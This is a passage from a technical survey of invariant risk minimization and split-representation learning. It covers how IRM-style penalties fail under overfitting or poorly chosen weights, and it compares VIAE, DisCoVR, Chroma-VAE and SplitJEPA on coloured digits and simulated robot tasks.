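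This happens because the mean label given shape +1 is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments, so no single prediction matches all of them. Summed over the environments, the shape rule's penalty is only 0.00005, and its loss is 0.37 lower than the constant's. The constant therefore has the better objective once λ exceeds about 7,300, the ratio of the loss difference to the penalty. Kamath and colleagues saw the same pattern with IRMv1. The exact and shifted environments gave similar results for small λ, but as λ increased, the solution for the shifted ones switched abruptly to 0.

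When λ is too high, the network's outputs are close to zero for every image and its training loss is no better than guessing. The natural reaction is to lower λ, but if it goes too low, the network uses colour again. In the standard two-bit environments, λ had to exceed 87 for the shape rule to beat ERM. The upper limit on λ rises with the number of samples per environment.

A more direct remedy is to require only that the shared classifier's loss in each environment be within some ε of the best possible. Kamath and colleagues consider finding a practical version of this for the original form of IRM an open problem.

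### A representation that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues' encoder, described earlier, drops the spurious features only for inputs close to the training environments. Their bounds show how hard this encoder is to detect. In the simplified case where the spurious features have variance 1, an input counts as close if its spurious features lie within a distance of √(εd) of their mean for either label in some training environment, where d is the number of spurious features and ε is greater than 1.

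The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

and the invariance penalty shrinks in proportion to p². With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million. A researcher who inspected held-out images from the training environments would meet, on average, one exception in about 270,000.

If a new environment's means are at least (√ε + δ)√d away from all the training means, the share of its examples that fall inside a ball is at most 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π), where E is the number of training environments. With ten training environments and δ = 3, this bound is 0.05%, so the predictions match ERM's on at least 99.95% of examples. If the spurious links also reverse strongly enough, and ERM's classifier suited each training environment reasonably well, the error rate is above 97%.

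Every Colored MNIST environment contains red and green digits of both classes, so the test has no unfamiliar combination of colour and class and cannot show this failure in its pure form. A held-out environment that looks unlike the training ones is a better check. Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss covering the range of possible environments in training as a remedy, but they expect ERM to do just as well in that case.

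### Networks that fit every training label

The previous construction needs a contrived encoder, but ordinary overfitting is a more common cause of the same result. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that fitting all the training data can prevent a classifier from being invariant, even in a linear problem where invariance is otherwise achievable.

In the paper's model, each input is y(μ_c + θμ_s) plus Gaussian noise, where y is the label, μ_c is the stable direction, μ_s is the spurious one, and θ differs between two training environments. The inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. A classifier "separates" the data if every training example lies on the correct side of the boundary by at least some margin, which may be very small.

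The argument is easiest to follow if θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second:

1. Nothing in the sample shows where μ_c lies outside the directions that the examples span, so adding such a direction to the classifier has almost no effect on new data. The useful part of the classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label.
2. In high dimensions the noise in one example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in every other. An example therefore gets most of its margin from its own weight in the sum, and that weight has to be positive.
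3. Only examples from the first environment contain μ_s, so the classifier's spurious component is proportional to their total weight.
4. An invariant classifier needs that total to be zero, which contradicts step 2.

If the signal strengths are suitable and there are enough dimensions, any learned classifier that separates the data will, with 99% probability, have an error of at least 50% for some θ between −1 and 1. Some invariant classifiers, including μ_c, do separate the data, but no procedure can pick them out from the sample. In general, the proof needs the spurious signal to be much stronger than the stable one, though signals of similar strength are enough when the second environment is small or the margin is large. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but have not proved it.

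IRMv1's penalty also becomes ineffective when a network fits the training labels closely. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, show that if the total training loss is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the loss's derivative changes as the dummy weight varies. This holds because one gradient step on the dummy weight would lower the loss by at least the penalty divided by 2L, and the loss cannot fall below zero. The bound is loose while label noise keeps the loss high. For ERM in the two-bit environment with β = 0.1, it is 0.19, about a hundred times the actual penalty. But if a large network memorises the flipped labels, its loss and penalty both approach zero, whatever features it uses.

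Wald and colleagues simulated their model with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. With few dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx, CORAL and GroupDRO were all more robust than ERM. As the number of dimensions grew, all four reached 100% training accuracy and lost their advantage, and IRMv1 became practically identical to ERM.

Training accuracy is a good first check. On standard Colored MNIST, shape and colour together allow at most 85% accuracy, so a network that reaches 99% in training has memorised individual images. A low invariance penalty on those images is then little evidence that the network ignores colour. The penalty is more reliable when computed on held-out images from the same environments.

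The remedy from Wald and colleagues is to impose invariance in a second stage, on a model too small to overfit:

1. Split each environment's data in two. On the first half, train one classifier per environment.
2. On the second half, learn just two numbers, the weights with which to combine these classifiers. Require the average output for examples with label +1 to be the same in both environments.

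For example, if θ is 1 for the first classifier and 0.5 for the second, the first approximates μ_c + μ_s and the second μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Adding them with weights of −0.5 and 1 cancels the spurious part and leaves 0.5μ_c. In the simulations, this method stayed robust as the dimensions grew.

They also tried a variant on Waterbirds that penalises the difference between how often the classifier misses positive examples on land and on water backgrounds. Added to ordinary training, the penalty narrowed this gap only until the model had about 1,000 features and fitted all the training data. In the two-stage version, it narrowed the gap by a modest 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

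Sparse IRM takes a different approach to the same cause. According to Yoshida and Slavakis, it prunes a large network during invariant training so that the network has too little capacity left to fit everything. But Sparse IRM keeps IRMv1's condition, so the false solutions that mix shape and colour are still possible.

### Dropping too much of the shape

A low test score does not always mean that the encoder uses colour. It may have lost part of the shape. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance. Suppose that Z contains all the stable features and O only some of them. O is over-invariant if

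E[Y | O] = E[Y | Z] in training, but E[Y | O] ≠ E[Y | Z] at test.

If every training photograph of a cow shows both head and legs, an encoder can ignore the legs without doing worse in training, but it can then fail on a cow whose head is behind a tree.

Greyscale test images help distinguish the two problems on coloured digits. The next table gives accuracy in percent from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

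| Method | Training | Test, colour reversed | Test, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.5 | 14.2 | 70.7 |
| IRM | 71.5 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| V-REx | 72.1 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Fishr | 71.3 | 69.2 | 70.4 |

On greyscale images, ERM scores four points higher than IRM, even though it relies on colour when colour is available. The IRM network's score rises by only 1.4 points when colour is removed, so most of its shortfall from the 75% ceiling probably comes from recognising shape poorly. Its greyscale score varied by 2.3 points between runs, so the gap to ERM is only suggestive.

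Their own evidence for over-invariance starts with a simulation. The input has eight stable and eight spurious dimensions, and the stable ones differ in how noisy they are. After training a small network with IRMv1 or V-REx, they set all but a few dimensions to zero and measured the size of the resulting representation. Some stable dimensions produced a much weaker response than others. This is weak evidence of harm, because the least noisy dimensions determine the label almost perfectly on their own, so a network can neglect the rest with little loss of accuracy. Without a comparison to ERM, it is also unclear whether the invariance penalty was responsible. Pictures of what graph networks attend to are more direct evidence. They show that invariant methods often picked out only part of the structure that determined the label, or one of several such structures.

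DivIL adds a contrastive loss that needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each input, for instance by blanking out random pixels, and trains the encoder to match them to each other among other inputs. This rewards the encoder for keeping detail that the label does not require. DivIL also sets a fixed share of the dimensions to zero when it computes this loss.

The gains on coloured digits are small. Test accuracy rose from 65.3% to 66.4% for IRM, from 67.1% to 67.5% for V-REx, and by less than 0.1 points for Fishr, while results varied by about one point between runs. Blanking out pixels leaves a digit's colour intact, so the added loss also rewards the encoder for keeping colour, which may limit the benefit.

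The gains were larger in other tests. On artificial graphs with the strongest spurious link, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 66.9%, although both figures varied by around five points or more. Wang and colleagues also trained the language model GPT-2 to judge whether one sentence implies another, and tested it on text from different sources. ERM scored 54.7% and DivIL 59.2%. The invariance loss alone reached 56.6%. The contrastive loss alone reached 57.1%, so about half of the improvement can be had without the invariance loss.

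### What the repaired versions of IRM gain

Yoshida and Slavakis address training environments that are too similar. MM-REx extrapolates by combining the environments' losses with weights that may be negative, which works because a loss is an average over examples. IRMv1's penalty is the square of an average, so the same step is not valid for it. They therefore square the derivative for each example first and then average:

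Jₑ = E[(dℓ(w·f(X), Y)/dw at w = 1)²].

This quantity is never smaller than the original penalty. One version of the method, mm-IRMv1, penalises the worst weighted combination of the Jₑ, where the lower limit on the weights may be negative. The other, v-IRMv1, penalises their sum plus a multiple of their variance.

The change has a drawback when labels are noisy, because individual examples then have non-zero derivatives even under the ideal rule. In the standard two-bit model, Jₑ is 0.19 for the shape rule and 0 for the constant prediction, so a large λ again favours shrinking the outputs.

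They first tested a regression task like the earlier one with X₁ and X₂, but with five stable and five spurious inputs. Each environment has a noise level. The learned weights on the stable inputs should all be 1, and the table gives their mean squared error.

| Noise levels in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
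| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

Extrapolation helps most in the middle row. It still lowers the error when the environments are most alike, but none of the three methods finds a useful solution there, because setting every stable weight to zero would give an error of 1. Extrapolation can only enlarge existing differences between environments.

The next table shows percentage test accuracy on Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters. Bayesian IRM replaces the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers and encourages it to agree across environments, which is meant to reduce overfitting to a limited sample. BLOC-IRM returns to IRM's two-level problem and simplifies the inner level.

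| Method | Original | With variance version | With worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | – | – |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2 | 67.0 | 67.9 |

Bayesian IRM gains 1.8 points over IRMv1, and extrapolation adds up to 3.4. In the last 50 passes through the data, plain IRMv1 had a training penalty near zero but lower test accuracy than the extrapolated versions, which is consistent with overfitting the penalty. Network size also matters. In a small network of 0.3 million parameters, v-IRMv1 gained only 0.2 points over IRMv1 and mm-IRMv1 gained 1.3, with run-to-run variation of a similar size.

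These differences are small compared with the 34-point gap between ERM and plain IRMv1. They also rest on three runs each, with settings chosen on data from the test environment. The differences shrink on PACS, where a model trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches classifies paintings. ERM scored 76.7% there, and the best of the nine IRM variants scored 76.5%.

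## Training the variant part, with and without reconstruction

The objectives described so far act only on the invariant part, and whatever the encoder removes from it is lost. A variant part can hold the removed information, but it needs its own training signal. Most methods get that signal from a decoder that reconstructs the input from both parts. Others compare representations directly, without reconstructing the input.

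### What a decoder adds and what it costs

A reconstruction loss measures the difference between an input and the decoder's output, often as squared error summed over pixels. To keep this loss low, the invariant and variant parts must together hold nearly everything that distinguishes one image from another. An encoder trained only to predict the label need not keep a digit's slant, and an invariance penalty can make it drop part of the digit's shape as well.

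Retaining information does not by itself make a classifier robust. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on coloured digits without labels, froze it and fitted a classifier to its representation. A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution over representations, and its loss penalises that distribution for departing from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The classifier was 89.7% accurate when colours followed the label as in training and 11.4% when the link reversed. Plain ERM scored 87.8% and 17.8% on the same tests. The VAE's training did not push it to discard colour, and colour predicted the training labels better than shape did.

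A decoder also uses capacity on detail unrelated to the task, because squared error weights every pixel equally. Suppose each MNIST image has a white square of 7 by 7 pixels added in one of two corners, so that the square carries a single bit of information. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, leaving out the square would add 49 to the squared error, more than half of the roughly 88 that leaving out an average digit would add.

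### A decoder can undo leakage

The more serious problem is that reconstruction does not determine which part holds what. Hua and colleagues prove this with a short construction. Let z_H be the factors that related observations share, let z_L be the factors that vary, and let f be the process that turns them into an observation. Take any smooth function ψ of the variant factors and add it to the invariant ones:

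z̃_H = z_H + ψ(z_L), z̃_L = z_L.

Then give the decoder the job of subtracting it again:

f̃(z̃_H, z̃_L) = f(z̃_H − ψ(z̃_L), z̃_L).

The new decoder produces exactly the same observations as f. In their example each part has one dimension and ψ(z_L) = z_L².

| True factors (z_H, z_L) | Leaky representation | What the decoder recovers for z_H |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 − 1² = 2 |
| (2, 2) | (6, 2) | 6 − 2² = 2 |

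Both observations have the same invariant factor, 2, but the "invariant" part of the leaky representation is 3 for one and 6 for the other. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so neither more data nor a better decoder would reveal the leak.

Common additions to the loss prevent some leaks but not others. A penalty on correlation between the two parts doesn't prevent a leak where one part is z_H + z_L² and the other is z_L, if z_L is distributed symmetrically around zero, because z_L² is then uncorrelated with z_L. A VAE's Gaussian prior would penalize this leak, since z_H + z_L² is not Gaussian, but it doesn't rule out rotations. If z_H and z_L are independent standard Gaussians, so are (z_H + z_L)/√2 and (z_H − z_L)/√2, and the decoder can rotate them back. Besides reconstruction, the model needs a training signal that indicates which observations share which latent factors.

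### VIAE: one encoder per environment

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, use environment labels for this purpose and no class labels. Their variational invariant autoencoder (VIAE) has the design described in the background section, with one shared encoder, one encoder per environment and one decoder. For an image x from environment e, that environment's encoder first computes the variant part, z_e. The shared encoder then takes x and z_e and outputs the invariant part, z_inv.

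Training minimises

−E[log p(x | z_inv, z_e)] + KL(q_e(z_e | x) ‖ N(μ_e, I)) + E[KL(q(z_inv | x, z_e) ‖ N(0, I))].

The first term is the reconstruction loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For the Gaussians used here, a coordinate with mean m and variance s adds ½(s + (m − μ)² − 1 − log s) to the divergence, where μ is the prior mean of that coordinate. Each environment has its own prior mean μ_e for the variant part, and these means are orthogonal to one another. The prior for the invariant part is the same in every environment.

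The shared encoder takes z_e as input because an image mixes invariant and variant factors, so knowing one helps to estimate the other. In the linear version of the model, the best shared encoder subtracts the estimated contribution of z_e from the image before estimating z_inv.

The priors encourage the model to separate invariant from variant features. A property that is common in one environment and rare in another fits the variant part, whose prior mean can shift between environments, better than the invariant part, whose prior is fixed. But the priors encourage this only where the environments differ, and with two environments the prior means differ along a single line. In every direction perpendicular to that line, the variant part has the same prior in both environments, so it can store a digit's slant for the same penalty as the invariant part. This may be why a probe can still predict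 the digit from VIAE's variant part well above chance.

Norman and Meir's linear method, principal invariant component analysis (PICA), applies the criterion without a neural network. Given the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ of two environments, it finds the direction u along which the data vary most, subject to (Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0. In their example, an invariant factor with variance 1 acts along (1, 1, 1), and a variant factor acts along (1, 1, −1) with variance 10 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The solution must be perpendicular to (1, 1, −1), and the perpendicular direction with the most variance is (1, 1, 2)/√6. The variance along it is about 2.7 in both environments. Ordinary principal component analysis would choose a direction close to (1, 1, −1), along which the variance is about 30 in the first environment and 6 in the second.

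### SMNIST, SCMNIST and the blue digits

Norman and Meir tested VIAE on two datasets of their own:

- **SMNIST** adds a white 7 × 7 square to each digit image, in the top left corner in one training environment and the bottom right in the other. The test environments have the square in the two remaining corners.
- **SCMNIST** shows every digit in red in one training environment and every digit in green in the other. The test environment has blue digits.

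SCMNIST poses a different problem from Colored MNIST. Both of its environments contain about the same mix of digits, so colour indicates the environment but does not predict the label. A classifier trained with ERM would therefore gain nothing from using colour. VIAE only constrains the invariant part to have the same distribution in every environment. In Colored MNIST, colour alone meets that condition just as shape does, and without labels nothing in the loss favours shape. VIAE's results on SCMNIST are therefore not evidence that it would work on Colored MNIST.

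The main demonstration moves an image from one environment to another. The model encodes the image, keeps z_inv, draws a new z_e from the target environment's prior and decodes the pair. In the examples, a red digit becomes a green digit of the same shape. Norman and Meir argue that this is another way to solve the original problem, because once every picture of a cow or camel has a desert background, the background no longer predicts the animal.

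An image from a new environment has no encoder of its own, so Norman and Meir pass it through all the training environments' encoders and average the outputs. This works reasonably well for squares in new corners but fails on blue digits. They explain that the blue channel is zero in every training image, so the training environments do not span the "blue dimension". A weight that multiplies an input of zero receives no gradient, so the weights that read the blue channel keep roughly their random starting values, and a blue digit reaches the network only through those weights. Norman and Meir show both the success and the failure with example pictures and do not report a score.

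### What forces the separation in other autoencoders

Several other designs also pair a split representation with a decoder. They differ mainly in what they add to it.

Domain Separation Networks (Bousmalis et al., 2016) have a shared encoder, a private encoder for each domain and a shared decoder. One penalty pushes the shared and private parts of each example to be orthogonal, and another makes the shared parts from two domains hard to tell apart. The first penalty removes only linear overlap, so it would miss the z_L² leak. The second can penalize that leak only if the distribution of z_L² differs between domains.

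The domain-invariant variational autoencoder (DIVA), by Ilse and colleagues, relies on classifiers instead. It trains one to predict the domain from the variant part, and it gives that part a prior that depends on the domain. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that this encourages domain information in the variant part but does not penalise it in the invariant part. The KL terms only mildly discourage storing the same information in both parts.

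DisCoVR adds two loss terms. One comes from an adversarial classifier, which acts on the invariant part like the discriminator in domain-adversarial training. The other comes from a second decoder, which must rebuild the input from the invariant part alone, so the encoder can't defeat the classifier by removing all information from that part.

Slavutsky and colleagues tested this on digits whose shape is always in the blue channel, with either red or green removed depending on the environment. If the invariant part contains no information about the environment, a decoder given only that part should produce an average of the two colourings. With correct environment labels, DisCoVR and DIVA came almost equally close to this average, with errors of 0.064 and 0.065. When 30% of the labels were wrong, DisCoVR's error rose to 0.087 and DIVA's to 0.106. The extra terms therefore helped mainly when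 the labels were unreliable.

In *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, Sun, Wu and colleagues base the separation on a causal graph. In their model, LaCIM, hidden factors S cause the label, S and other hidden factors Z together produce the image, and a hidden common cause links S with Z to a degree that varies between environments. They fit a VAE to the images and labels of all environments. For a new image, they search for the values of S and Z that best explain it, then predict the label from S alone. They prove that S can be recovered without mixing in Z, under conditions that include an invertible image-forming process and enough variety in the link between S and Z. One condition is that there are at least as many environments as values of the hidden common cause.

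LaCIM allows a spurious feature to predict the label within each environment, so it fits Colored MNIST better than VIAE does. But it assumes that Z gives no further information about the label once S is known. The standard Colored MNIST recipe breaks this assumption because colour depends on the noisy label.

Yang and colleagues' Chroma-VAE needs no environments. It splits the representation into a small block and a large one, rebuilds the image from both, and trains a classifier on the small block only. The small block fills with a simple feature that predicts the label well, and the decoder makes the large block store the rest of the image. A second classifier, trained on the large block after the encoder is frozen, makes the final predictions. On coloured digits with a colour flip rate of 0.1 in training, this second classifier scored 72.5% on similar data and 72.4% with colour reversed,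 close to the ceiling of 75%. The classifier on the small block scored 89.0% on similar data and 14.5% with colour reversed.

These scores are excellent for a method trained on only one distribution, but they depend on the spurious feature being simpler and stronger than the stable one. On the twin dataset of Lin and colleagues, where colour is the stable feature, Chroma-VAE would presumably set colour aside too, predict from shape and be right in only about 10% of test cases. Yang and colleagues also expect difficulty with spurious features that take a lot of information to describe, such as a whole landscape.

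| Design | Information needed | What separates the parts | When separation can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Separation Networks | Domains | Orthogonality, and matching of the shared parts | The parts overlap nonlinearly |
| DIVA | Domains and labels | Classifiers and priors for each part | The invariant part keeps a copy of domain information |
| DisCoVR | Environments | An adversary, and a second decoder for the invariant part | The adversary has too little weight |
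| LaCIM | Environments and labels | Only one part causes the label | The other part says more about the label |
| Chroma-VAE | Labels | Only a small block receives the label's gradient | The stable feature is the simpler one |
| VIAE | Environments | Separate encoders and priors | The spurious feature is equally common everywhere |

### How the weights move information between the parts

Each of these losses is a weighted sum of several terms, and the relative weights affect where information ends up. Yang and colleagues varied β, the weight on the KL term of Chroma-VAE. Raising β reduces the relative weight of reconstruction. The table gives the percent accuracy of the classifier on the large block, which should hold the shape.

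| β | Colour as in training | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| 1 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 72.9 | 71.2 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that a high β fails because the model cannot disentangle colour and digit, which are both correlated with the label. A simpler explanation, based on the scores, is that the large block loses the shape without gaining colour. If colour were leaking into the block, accuracy would rise in the first column and fall in the second, but it falls towards 50% in both. The columns separate in the direction that leakage would produce only at β = 0.5, and the gap of 1.7 points is small.

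The sizes of the blocks also matter. The best setting used 32 dimensions, with a quarter of them in the small block. When Yang and colleagues enlarged that block, it encoded the digit as well as the colour, and the other block encoded less of the shape. They recommend first choosing a total size that gives good reconstructions, then dividing it between the blocks. Someone who knows the spurious feature can check the division by keeping one block, filling the other with random values, and looking at the decoded pictures.

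In DisCoVR, the adversary's weight has a threshold. Slavutsky and colleagues varied this weight on points from a rolled-up sheet, where the environment is the half of the sheet that a point comes from. They flipped 30% of the environment labels, so a label shares at most 0.08 nats of mutual information with the true half. The table gives estimates of mutual information in nats.

| Adversary weight | Environment and invariant part | Environment and variant part | The two parts |
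|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.887 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.480 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

With an adversary weight of up to 4, the information about the environment stays in the wrong part. At a weight of 6, nearly all of it has moved to the right one. A researcher who tried only small weights could easily conclude that the adversary has no effect.

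An adversary can also remove too much when no decoder reconstructs the data from the invariant part alone. Slavutsky and colleagues measured this on blood cells, some of which had received an immune stimulant. They clustered the invariant parts and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the clusters matched cell type and stimulation. A good invariant part scores high for cell type and low for stimulation. Adding an adversary to an earlier design, CSVAE, lowered the stimulation score from 0.187 to 0.002 but also lowered the cell type score from 0.702 to 0.406. DisCoVR scored 0.002 for stimulation and 0.716 for cell type.

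### Splitting by comparison alone

It may be possible to leave out the decoder if it does not determine the split. In the earlier example, the invariant part of the leaky representation was 3 for one observation and 6 for the other. If the training data identify these two observations as a pair with the same invariant factor, a loss that penalises squared differences within pairs can detect the leak without a decoder. The penalty is (3 − 6)² = 9 for the leaky representation and 0 for the correct one.

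Von Kügelgen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2021. They call the shared factors content and the changing ones style. The data consist of pairs of views with the same content and partly different style, such as a photograph and a recoloured copy. The encoder minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x′ are the two views, g is the encoder and H is entropy. The distance alone would allow a constant output, and the entropy term excludes it by rewarding outputs that spread over the whole available range. If the output has as many dimensions as the content, the encoder recovers the content up to an invertible transformation. Matching within pairs stops the output from depending on style, and spreading it out stops different contents from sharing the same output. Content and style may be correlated, and style may even depend on content.

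The theorem does not cover a variant part, because the encoder drops the style. Adding a second block for the variant part creates the opposite problem, since invariant information can leak into it. If the variant part holds z_L + z_H instead of z_L, the invariant part still matches perfectly within pairs, so a loss on the invariant part cannot detect the leak.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* trains both parts with labels instead of pairs. It uses two separate encoders and three terms:

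- a contrastive loss that groups the invariant part by label;
- a contrastive loss that groups the variant part by environment, or by label and environment together;
- α times a penalty on the invariant part, which compares how strongly each example matches others from its own environment and from different ones.

The decoder that produced the exchanged digits and colours described earlier plays no role in this training.

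The encoders are separate networks and no loss term involves both parts, so the variant part's loss sends no gradient to the invariant part. It can affect the invariant part only indirectly, for instance by influencing when training stops. The paper calls the variant part's contribution to the results "unresolved" and reports that versions without it show the same benefit in some settings. For predicting the label, this amounts to an invariant method with a second model trained beside it.

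The penalty compares sums of log probabilities, which depend on group size, and this matters when there are more than two environments. With two equal environments, the penalty is close to zero when an example matches both equally well. With three equal environments, there are twice as many examples from the other environments as from the example's own, so the penalty is zero only if their average log probability is half as negative, say −4 against −8. Each example would have to match the other environments much better than its own. That cannot hold for all examples at once, because on average examples are at least as similar to their own environment as to the others, apart from a tiny correction. The penalty is then lowest when all the representations are nearly identical, and the label loss has to counteract this.

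On coloured digits with two training environments, raising α from 0 to 192 increased test accuracy from 25.5% to 82.9%, compared with 37.8% for ERM and 37.0% for IRM. This version has ten classes, and all the test digits are white, so colour is absent at test rather than reversed. The researchers chose 192 after seeing the test results, and would have chosen 0 if they had used validation data from the training environments. Results varied by 12 points between runs.

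### SplitJEPA: three losses and a theorem

SplitJEPA tries to recover both parts without a decoder. It belongs to the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another, instead of predicting pixels. Write r for the full representation and r_H for its invariant part. Hua and colleagues combine three losses:

- **Prediction:** ½E‖r⁽¹⁾ − r⁽²⁾‖² over pairs of states that follow each other in time.
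- **Invariance:** E‖r_H⁽¹⁾ − r_H⁽²⁾‖² over matched pairs, which share the invariant factors and may differ in the variant ones.
- **Variance:** a penalty that keeps the representation from collapsing to a constant.

The theorem assumes that the hidden state z is a standard Gaussian vector, and that each state follows from the last by

z⁽²⁾ = ρz⁽¹⁾ + √(1 − ρ²) · noise, with ρ between 0 and 1.

It also assumes that the representation has mean zero and identity covariance, and that the researcher knows the size of each part. Under these assumptions, a four-step proof shows that the best representation recovers the invariant and variant factors separately, up to a rotation or reflection within each part.

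1. **Prediction makes the representation linear.** A linear function of the state has a correlation of ρ between consecutive steps, and a purely quadratic one has ρ². With the variance fixed, the prediction loss is lowest for the highest correlation, so it favours linear functions. Take ρ = 0.5 and the leak z_H + z_L². Its variance is 1 + 2 = 3 and its covariance between steps is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, so its correlation is 0.33. After rescaling to variance 1, its loss is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for z_H alone.
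2. **The covariance condition leaves only rotations and reflections.** The representation is now Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q. The invariant part is r_H = A₁₁z_H + A₁₂z_L, where A₁₂ measures how much of the variant factors has leaked in.
3. **Matched pairs remove this leak.** Within a pair, r_H changes by A₁₂ times the change in z_L. If the pairs together cover every direction of z_L, r_H can stay constant only if A₁₂ is zero.
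4. **Orthogonality removes the opposite leak.** An orthogonal matrix with a zero block in the upper right must also have one in the lower left. In two dimensions, a rotation by an angle θ has −sin θ in one corner and sin θ in the other, so both vanish together.

Step 4 prevents the variant part from holding a copy of the invariant factors, which matching alone does not. No single pair has to change every variant factor, so one set of pairs can change the camera and another the lighting. But if camera and lighting always change in the same proportion, some combination of them never changes, and that combination can end up in the invariant part.

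Hua and colleagues also bound the leak when matching is imperfect. If the mean squared difference of r_H within pairs is at most ε, and the mean squared change in the variant factors is at least μ in every direction, the size of A₁₂ is at most √(ε/μ). With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 for μ = 0.25 but 1 for μ = 0.01, so weak variation in a single direction can make the guarantee useless.

Step 1 depends on every factor having the same ρ. Suppose lighting changes slowly, with ρ = 0.9, and a cube's position changes quickly, with ρ = 0.3. The square of the lighting variable then has a correlation of 0.81 between consecutive time steps, so the prediction loss is lower if the representation stores lighting and its square than if it stores lighting and the cube's position. In a robot's video, the ρ values of a fixed camera and a moving arm differ at least this much.

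### SplitJEPA on simulated data

The simulated state had four invariant and four variant dimensions, and a smooth nonlinear map turned it into observations. Hua and colleagues trained one encoder with the prediction and variance losses and then froze it. They computed the split directly from 30,000 matched pairs, taking the four directions in which pairs differed least as the invariant part and the rest as the variant part. GRIT, described earlier, similarly removes the directions with the largest differences.

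The table compares this with LeJEPA, an existing JEPA that has no splitting mechanism, and with pairs matched at random. R² measures how well a linear map from each part recovers its true factors. The last four columns come from a harder test where the observations mix all eight dimensions thoroughly.

| Method | Invariant R² | Variant R² | Size of A₁₂ | Size of A₂₁ | Invariant R², mixed | Variant R², mixed | A₁₂, mixed | A₂₁, mixed |
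|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.329 | 0.330 | 0.678 | 0.677 | 1.094 | 1.091 |
| Random pairs | 0.713 | 0.710 | 1.060 | 1.061 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 1.124 | 1.122 |
| SplitJEPA | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

LeJEPA does surprisingly well in the first test, given that it has no way to separate the parts. A random rotation in eight dimensions would give an A₁₂ of about 1.4, so the encoder's coordinates must already have been aligned with the true ones. The mixed test is more informative, and SplitJEPA has a large advantage on it.

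The quality of the encoder limits how well the invariant and variant parts can be separated. When Hua and colleagues made the map from state to observation more nonlinear, the R² for the whole state fell from 0.998 to 0.877, and A₁₂ rose from 0.003 to 0.139.

They also estimated how much time is saved by leaving out the decoder. They compared SplitJEPA with V3, a 2025 method that has an encoder and a decoder, and measured how long each took to reach an average R² of 0.99 over the two parts. SplitJEPA reached it in all five runs, after 3.2 seconds on average. V3 reached it in three, and averaged 8.5 seconds with the failed runs counted at their full length. The decoder may not account for the whole difference, though, because V3 received groups with the same style, while SplitJEPA received pairs with the same content.

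### SplitJEPA on robot tasks

The robot experiments use two simulated tasks. In PushCube, an arm pushes a cube to a goal, and in PickCube it grasps the cube and carries it there. The training data contain 800 successful runs per task. Some matched pairs show the same moment from a base camera and a side camera. Others come from different runs with the same cube and goal positions, aligned roughly by how far each run has progressed. Here a neural network is trained on all three losses at once, with a predictor that also receives the robot's action.

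A small network then learned from each representation to imitate the recorded actions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the cube came within 10 cm of the goal. The shifts rotate the camera by 10 degrees, dim the light to 60%, or do both. R3M is a pretrained visual encoder for robots, and "raw images" means a policy trained directly on pixels.

| Representation | Push, no shift | Push, camera | Push, light | Push, both | Pick, no shift | Pick, camera | Pick, light | Pick, both |
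|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 98.0 | 12.8 | 98.3 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| R3M | 97.7 | 48.0 | 90.7 | 25.8 | 32.0 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| LeJEPA | 67.3 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 28.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| SplitJEPA, invariant part | 99.3 | 71.5 | 99.7 | 64.5 | 45.0 | 30.3 | 42.7 | 28.3 |

Giving the policy the variant part as well changed these results only slightly. In PickCube, several methods score exactly 10.0% with no variation between runs, probably because the cube starts within 10 cm of the goal in a tenth of the trials, so the gains there are larger than they look.

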